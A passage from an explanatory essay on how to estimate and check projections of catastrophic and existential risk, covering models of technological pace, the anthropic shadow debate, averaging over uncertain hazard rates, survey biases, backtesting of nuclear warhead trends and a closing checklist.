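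That result is fragile because it assumes that the same sacrifice protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works like that, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates how widely protection is shared. The higher threshold also applies only after safety spending has begun, around 2049 in the basic simulation, and only if governments respond as well as the planner does.

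In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine both kinds of risk and conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". In passages from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, they explain that transition risk can set an upper limit on the safest speed, but that this speed stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

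A small calculation shows why. Let today's speed be 1, let *a* be the yearly state risk, and let *b* be the yearly transition risk at today's speed. The risk from each step of technological progress is

*R*(*s*) = *a*/*s* + *b s*^(ζ−1)

Going slowly makes the *a*/*s* term large, and when ζ is above 1, going quickly makes the other term large. The safest speed satisfies *s*^ζ = *a*/(*b*(ζ − 1)). With ζ at 2, it is √(*a*/*b*), so today's speed is the safest if state and transition risk are equal today. If transition risk is nine times state risk, the safest speed is a third of today's, and if it is a ninth of state risk, the safest speed is three times today's.

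The safest speed of technological progress is positive in all three cases, but in one of them the world should give up two-thirds of its progress. A positive safest speed may still be well below the present one, so it doesn't follow from the paper, as 2PM infers, that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions".

The calculation also adds up risk over levels of technology, so it assumes humanity will eventually pass through them all. Over a fixed period, stopping can still be safer, as in the simulation with state risk alone. If state and transition risk are both 0.1% a year, stopping cuts the chance of catastrophe over the next century from 18% to 9.5%.

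All of this changes the speed of every technology together, but people can also change the order in which technologies are developed. If a vaccine platform would halve the danger of a certain experiment, developing the platform first halves that risk however fast technology advances. Gan examines this for AI. In one plan, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original course of development using a smaller share of its growing computing power, and puts the rest into more safety research. The estimated chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and delay within a year. Gan's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk.

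### Telling the assumptions apart

Each assumption predicts a different response when the pace of invention doubles or falls to zero, if safety policy stays the same.

| Where the danger lies | Yearly risk if the pace doubles | If invention stops | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the level of technology | Follows the same curve twice as fast, up or down | Stays at its current level | Accidents continue at the same rate when nothing new appears |
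| In each invention, independently | Doubles immediately | Falls to zero | Accidents follow introductions, at a constant number per introduction |
| In the accumulated stock of harmful inventions | Rises twice as steeply | Stays at its current level | Accidents increase with the number of technologies in use |
| In the logarithm of consumption | Rises twice as steeply if consumption also grows twice as fast | Levels off when consumption does | Each doubling of consumption adds the same number of accidents a year |
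| In simultaneous experiments (ζ = 2) | Quadruples immediately | Falls to zero | Accidents per introduction are higher in busy years |

Most of these models can't be told apart using the history since 1945, because the stock of technology, the pace of invention and world consumption have all risen together. The useful periods are those when only one of them changed. Most nuclear-armed states stopped explosive testing in the 1990s but kept their arsenals, and hardly anyone thinks that ending the tests ended the danger of nuclear war, so nuclear weapons are a clear case of state risk.

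A similar test would be possible for AI if a laboratory stopped training new models while customers kept using the old ones. Most of the danger would come from the models already in use if harmful incidents continued at the same rate, and from development if they nearly stopped. The laboratory would have to record when each incident happened, how long the model had been in use and how heavily people were using it.

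Measuring ζ requires more data. Suppose that 100 introductions in one year led to 10 accidents, and that the next year has 200 introductions. The expected number of accidents is 20 if ζ is 1, 28 if it is 1.5 and 40 if it is 2. If ζ is 1, chance could easily produce 28 accidents but would be unlikely to produce 40. The test would cover only ordinary accidents, and applying the result to catastrophes assumes that both respond to the pace of invention in the same way.

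## Checking an extrapolation for errors

A biased historical record, or a survey that pushed people towards certain answers, can make a projection wrong before anyone chooses a curve, so an analyst should check the inputs first and the curve last.

### The record that survivors see

Nobody can observe a past in which everyone died. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore makes asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other natural catastrophes look rarer than they are. They call the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow.

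In their example, an enormous eruption has an even chance of happening in any million years, and people survive such an eruption one time in ten. Among 200 planets like Earth, 100 would have an eruption over a million years, and people would survive on ten of those. Adding the 100 planets with no eruption leaves 110 that still have people, of which only ten, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. If the survivors estimate the chance from their own records, they will on average get 9% instead of 50%, which is 5.5 times too low.

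If *P* is the chance of the event and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the estimate is too low by a factor of (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*. This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing from history about events that would certainly kill everyone. They use this against a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe because the Earth has survived 4.5 billion years of more violent collisions caused by cosmic rays. If one of those collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be around to notice, so we would observe a surviving Earth whether or not such collisions are dangerous.

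Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The example starts with a known risk and works out what record survivors will see, whereas an analyst has to estimate the risk from the record. Survival is itself evidence of a lower risk, because people are more likely to survive for a long time if eruptions are rare.

Suppose people have survived 11 periods and find exactly one eruption in their past. The table compares two possible values for the chance of an eruption per period, again with a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption.

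| | If the chance is 1 in 11 | If the chance is 1 in 2 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 9.9% | 39% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

If eruptions never killed anyone, the evidence would still favour 1 in 11 by 72 to 1. Their deadliness therefore makes no difference to the estimate, and the observed frequency is a fair guide. According to Thomas, the anthropic shadow argument includes how surprising the record is for survivors but leaves out how surprising their survival is.

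Thomas argues that the Earth's survival is evidence of low risk, even though nobody on Earth could have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. She would clearly be entitled to treat the Earth's survival as evidence of low risk. People on Earth know everything relevant that she knows, so they should reach the same conclusion.

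Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence about risk. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, survives the first shot and must play again, with either the same gun or the other one. Players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive about once in 1,000 games. The two choices would be equally good if surviving the first shot taught the player nothing about which gun they had picked.

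The remaining dispute is about how to reason when there may be many inhabited planets. In a forum discussion started by *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), Lukas Finnveden considered two planets where the risk per period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, with even odds. After one safe period, ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%. If people reason as though they were drawn at random from everyone who ever lives on either planet, the probability falls only to 38.5%. They would learn nothing from survival only if they compared themselves solely with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Crisford considers that choice arbitrary, and Trammell doubted in the same discussion that anyone had defended it.

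The small difference in Finnveden's example comes from the doomsday argument, a separate idea. If humanity had a very long future, a person picked at random from everyone who ever lives would be unlikely to live as early as we do, so the future is probably short. Simpson (2016) used a version of this argument in *Apocalypse Now?* to put the risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a year. But the argument depends on where people fall in the sequence of all human lives, not on what particular technologies can do, so it can't explain why the risk would have changed in 1945.

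The dispute has little effect on the estimates used here. Thomas finds no selection effect in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model, so their bounds on natural extinction still hold. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) estimated the risk of cosmic disasters with a method designed to avoid the supposed bias. They found that such disasters happen at most about once every 2.5 billion years, whereas Thomas's simpler calculation gives once every 4.5 billion.

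Even if the anthropic shadow is real, the nuclear record needs little correction for it. If 2–7% of major nuclear wars would cause extinction, people would survive at least 93% of them, and the correction would raise the upper bound on the annual chance of such a war from 3.9% to at most 4.2%.

Ordinary survivorship bias is still a problem. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet's effects, because the researcher chose people who had already reached 100. A study of laboratory accidents would have the same flaw if it covered only laboratories that are still open.

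### Averaging over an unknown rate

Suppose that an analyst gives even odds to a hazard of 0.01% a year and a hazard of 1% a year. The average is about 0.5%, but using that average to calculate long-run survival gives the wrong answer. The analyst should calculate the chance of survival for each rate and average the results:

*S*(*t*) = ½e^(−0.0001*t*) + ½e^(−0.01*t*)

Averaging the survival probabilities across the possible hazards gives humanity a 48% chance of lasting 500 years, while assuming a constant hazard equal to their average gives 8%. Nearly all of the 48% comes from the possibility that the hazard is 0.01% a year, in which case humanity would very probably last 500 years.

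| Safe years so far | Odds of 0.01% against 1% | Expected yearly hazard | Chance of lasting this long | Chance at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50:50 | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 81 | 69:31 | 0.32% | 72% | 66% |
| 200 | 88:12 | 0.13% | 56% | 36% |
| 500 | 99:1 | 0.017% | 48% | 8% |

The expected hazard falls by more than a third in the first 81 years only because the analyst learns that the higher rate is less likely. The real hazard never changes. Honest estimates from 1945 to 2026 could therefore decline without the world becoming safer.

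Economists have a similar result for discount rates. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) describes Martin Weitzman's finding that someone who is unsure which constant rate is correct should use a rate that declines over time towards the lowest possible one. The expected hazard in the table above likewise falls towards 0.01%.

The speed of the decline depends on how uncertain the analyst was at the start. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives a convenient formula for beliefs that follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that can't be negative. With parameters α and β, which are unrelated to those in the economic models, the expected hazard starts at α/β and the chance of survival is

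*S*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *t*/β)^α

After *t* safe years the expected hazard is α/(β + *t*), so it halves after β years. If α is 1 and β is 200, the expected hazard starts at 0.5% a year and the chance of lasting 500 years is 29%. A more confident analyst might choose 4 and 800, which give the same starting hazard but a 14% chance. Complete certainty that the hazard is 0.5% gives 8%. Two people with the same best estimate of today's risk can therefore disagree about survival over 500 years only because one is more confident in that estimate.

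An analyst can use this to check a claim that the world has become safer. With the even odds in the table, 81 safe years would account for a fall in the estimated risk from 0.5% to 0.32%. A fall to 0.05% would need other evidence, such as better safeguards. Safe years also provide evidence only about dangers that existed at the time, so the decades since 1945 provide very little about the risk from an AI system released last month.

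Averaging over possible hazard rates matters even more over very long periods. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a forum post about a time-of-perils model, notes that the model's hazard never falls below 1 in 10,000 a year. With that floor, the chance of surviving another million years is about 1 in 10⁴³. Giving a 1% probability to a floor of one in a billion a year would raise that chance to about 1%.

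### How surveys distort small probabilities

Mistakes in estimating very small probabilities tend to push the average estimate up. Suppose 98 out of 100 people think a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the other two misread the question and answer 50%. The mean is then about 1%, a hundred times what nearly everyone believes. Nobody can make an equally large mistake in the other direction, because a probability can't be below zero.

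Using the median would remove the two mistakes, but it would also ignore a minority with good reasons to be worried. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Over a century, these convert to 0.05% and 0.18% a year, so using the mean instead of the median more than triples the annual rate. The mean is the right summary if every respondent is equally likely to be correct, for the same reason that one averages survival chances over possible hazards, but not if many high answers are careless.

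The answer format can also introduce errors. If a form accepts only whole percentages, anyone who wants to report a risk between zero and 1% must either enter zero or overstate it. The risk of natural extinction over a century, for example, is almost certainly below 0.7%.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. AI researchers gave dates 56 years apart when asked about automating tasks and about automating occupations. Respondents can also overlook the size of an event, which may be why superforecasters gave the same yearly rate for two nuclear wars of very different sizes.

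A low response rate can distort the result even when the questions are good. Suppose a tenth of researchers are very worried and would answer 40% on average, while the rest would answer 5%. The true mean is 8.5%. If the worried researchers are three times as likely to reply, they make up a quarter of the sample, and the mean rises to about 14%. AI Impacts found little sign of this bias in its survey, but it is much harder to rule out when a survey recruits people at an event about AI risk.

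Experts who rely on the same sources also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If *n* people's errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts are worth about two. Such dependence is easy to miss in a table of estimates. According to Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, Ord's estimate for AI relied on a survey of machine-learning researchers. His figure and that survey are therefore not two separate pieces of evidence.

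### Whether the methods can bear the weight

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and compared the methods behind them on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers with few resources, and usefulness for communication and policy. They found no best method, though some suit certain purposes better than others. For example, a quick survey may be enough to show that a hazard deserves study but a poor basis for fitting a growth curve.

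Cremer and Kemp are more critical, arguing that phrases such as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" are too vague for a scientific estimate because they don't specify how much potential must be lost or how permanent the loss must be. Whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe also depends on what kind of future someone values. One analyst might see a peaceful world that stops developing new technology as a catastrophe, while another might see it as a success. Cremer and Kemp would study the probability of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good.

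Cremer and Kemp's other main complaint is that many estimates treat hazards one at a time. Climate scientists also consider how exposed and vulnerable people are and how governments respond, since a response can itself cause harm. A moderate volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it disabled infrastructure that many countries depend on. Cremer and Kemp also think researchers rank AI above better-studied dangers partly because nobody can rule out a speculative story about it. They doubt that anyone can predict whether a particular disaster would permanently change humanity's future, given that economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead.

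The criticism that definitions are vague is hard to dispute, and forecasters can fix the problem. The 2022 tournament, for example, defined extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. More complex models are harder to justify without more data. If a model multiplies ten probabilities and each could be wrong by a factor of two, independent errors typically combine to a factor of about nine, or about 1,000 if they all go in the same direction.

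Governments also can't avoid the problem by refusing to use numbers, because a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out existential risk treats it as zero. Cremer and Kemp's call for a wider range of people to judge which risks are acceptable is a good reason to consult the public about values. But consulting the public wouldn't necessarily lower the estimates. In the 2024 nuclear survey, Americans put the probability of a war that kills 10 million people at twice the specialists' figure.

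### Testing a curve on data it has not seen

To backtest a method, an analyst applies it to data up to some past date and compares the forecast with what happened next. Nuclear warheads are a useful case because their number rose for four decades and then fell. Suppose an analyst in 1986 had drawn an exponential curve from a handful of warheads in 1945, say five, to that year's 70,300. The curve rises by 26% a year. The table compares its forecast for 2026 with those of simpler methods.

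| Method used in 1986 | Warheads forecast for 2026 | Forecast divided by actual number (12,187) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential from 1945 to 1986 | 780 million | 64,000 |
| Growth of 2% a year | 155,000 | 13 |
| Straight line from 1945 to 1986 | 139,000 | 11 |
| No change | 70,300 | 6 |

The exponential forecast is the least accurate, but a better growth curve would not have helped much. Even the forecast of no change was nearly six times too high, so any curve that kept rising would have been further off. The analyst could only have come close by predicting that the superpowers would agree to disarm and that the Soviet Union would collapse.

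The number of warheads depended on decisions by a few governments, which could reverse the trend when relations improved and can reverse it again. If the total continues to fall at its average rate since 1986, about 480 warheads will be left in 2100. If usable warheads instead keep growing at the 1.4% annual rate recorded in 2025, there will be about 27,000 of them in 2100. Both forecasts use current data but assume very different policies.

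Nuclear arms control is weaker evidence that other dangerous trends will reverse, because two governments owned most of the warheads and could count and dismantle them. Thousands of people now know how to build a virus from synthetic DNA, and a treaty can't remove that knowledge. Governments can still restrict the materials and equipment those people need, so an analyst should ask which parts of a trend governments can change.

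Extrapolations can err in either direction. Von Foerster's population curve proved far too high, but in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, a rate that soon proved too slow. An analyst should therefore backtest a method on several series, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and check whether it beats a forecast of no change.

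A successful backtest on ordinary events may still be weak evidence about extreme ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that extrapolation would be based on today's systems, while most of the concern is about future ones.

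### How far models diverge by 2100

When several models fit the past equally well, the difference between their forecasts shows how much they depend on the choice of model. The five models in the next table all have an illustrative hazard of 0.02% a year in 1945 and 0.1% a year in 2026.

| Model | Chance of surviving 1945–2026 | Yearly hazard in 2100 | Chance of catastrophe, 2026–2100 | Chance of catastrophe, 2026–2200 |
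|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump in 1985, then constant | 95% | 0.10% | 7% | 16% |
| Exponential to 2050, then falling at the same rate | 96% | 0.06% | 8% | 10% |
| Straight line | 95% | 0.17% | 10% | 28% |
| Exponential | 96% | 0.44% | 16% | 79% |
| Hyperbola | 97% | None: infinite in 2046 | 100% | 100% |

Humanity's survival until 2026 can't help to choose between the models. Excluding the hyperbola, their forecasts differ by a factor of only about two for 2100, but by a factor of eight for 2200.

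Uncertainty about today's hazard matters more over the shorter period. A constant hazard of 0.01% a year would give a 0.7% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and a constant 1% would give 52%. Someone forecasting the rest of this century should therefore put more effort into estimating the current hazard than into choosing between linear and exponential growth. A possible singularity is the exception, and anyone who includes a hyperbola should explain what happens when its formula breaks down.

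A claim about a tiny reduction in cumulative risk can also depend on an unstated assumption that the risk per century will be enormously lower far into the future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, discusses Bostrom's claim that, given a future of a billion years, reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be enormously valuable. Even that small a chance of lasting a billion years requires the risk to stay below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6), which is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than many estimates for this century.

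Thorstad also shows that a model can understate the cost of saving lives if it leaves out other dangers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk from biotechnology by one hundredth. Under their highest estimate of that risk, and assuming a future of a million years, the programme would cost about 13 cents per year of life saved. If the risk from all hazards together is 20% per century, humanity can expect only about five more centuries, and the cost rises to $50.

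### A checklist for published projections

1. **Event and period.** Find out exactly what counts as a catastrophe and by what date, then convert the figure to a yearly rate. Don't compare extinction with a disaster from which people recover.
2. **Record.** Check whether the author chose cases because they ended well. Don't raise the estimate just because only survivors can study the past.
3. **Uncertainty.** Look for a range of possible hazard rates. The author should average the chances of survival, not the rates.
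4. **Apparent decline.** Work out how much of a fall in the estimate could come from learning that the worst rates were wrong.
5. **Respondents.** Check how the survey found people, how many replied, how they could answer and which sources they shared. Compare the mean with the median.
6. **Backtest.** Fit the same kind of curve to earlier data, and see whether it predicts later years better than a forecast of no change.
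7. **Policy.** Identify who could stop or reverse the trend. Ask for separate forecasts if the answer depends on what they do.
8. **Other models.** Draw at least two other curves through the same data, and distrust any conclusion that only one of them supports.
9. **Other hazards and the long run.** Look for any minimum hazard that the model assumes, and for dangers it leaves out. Over thousands of years, these can matter more than everything else in the calculation.
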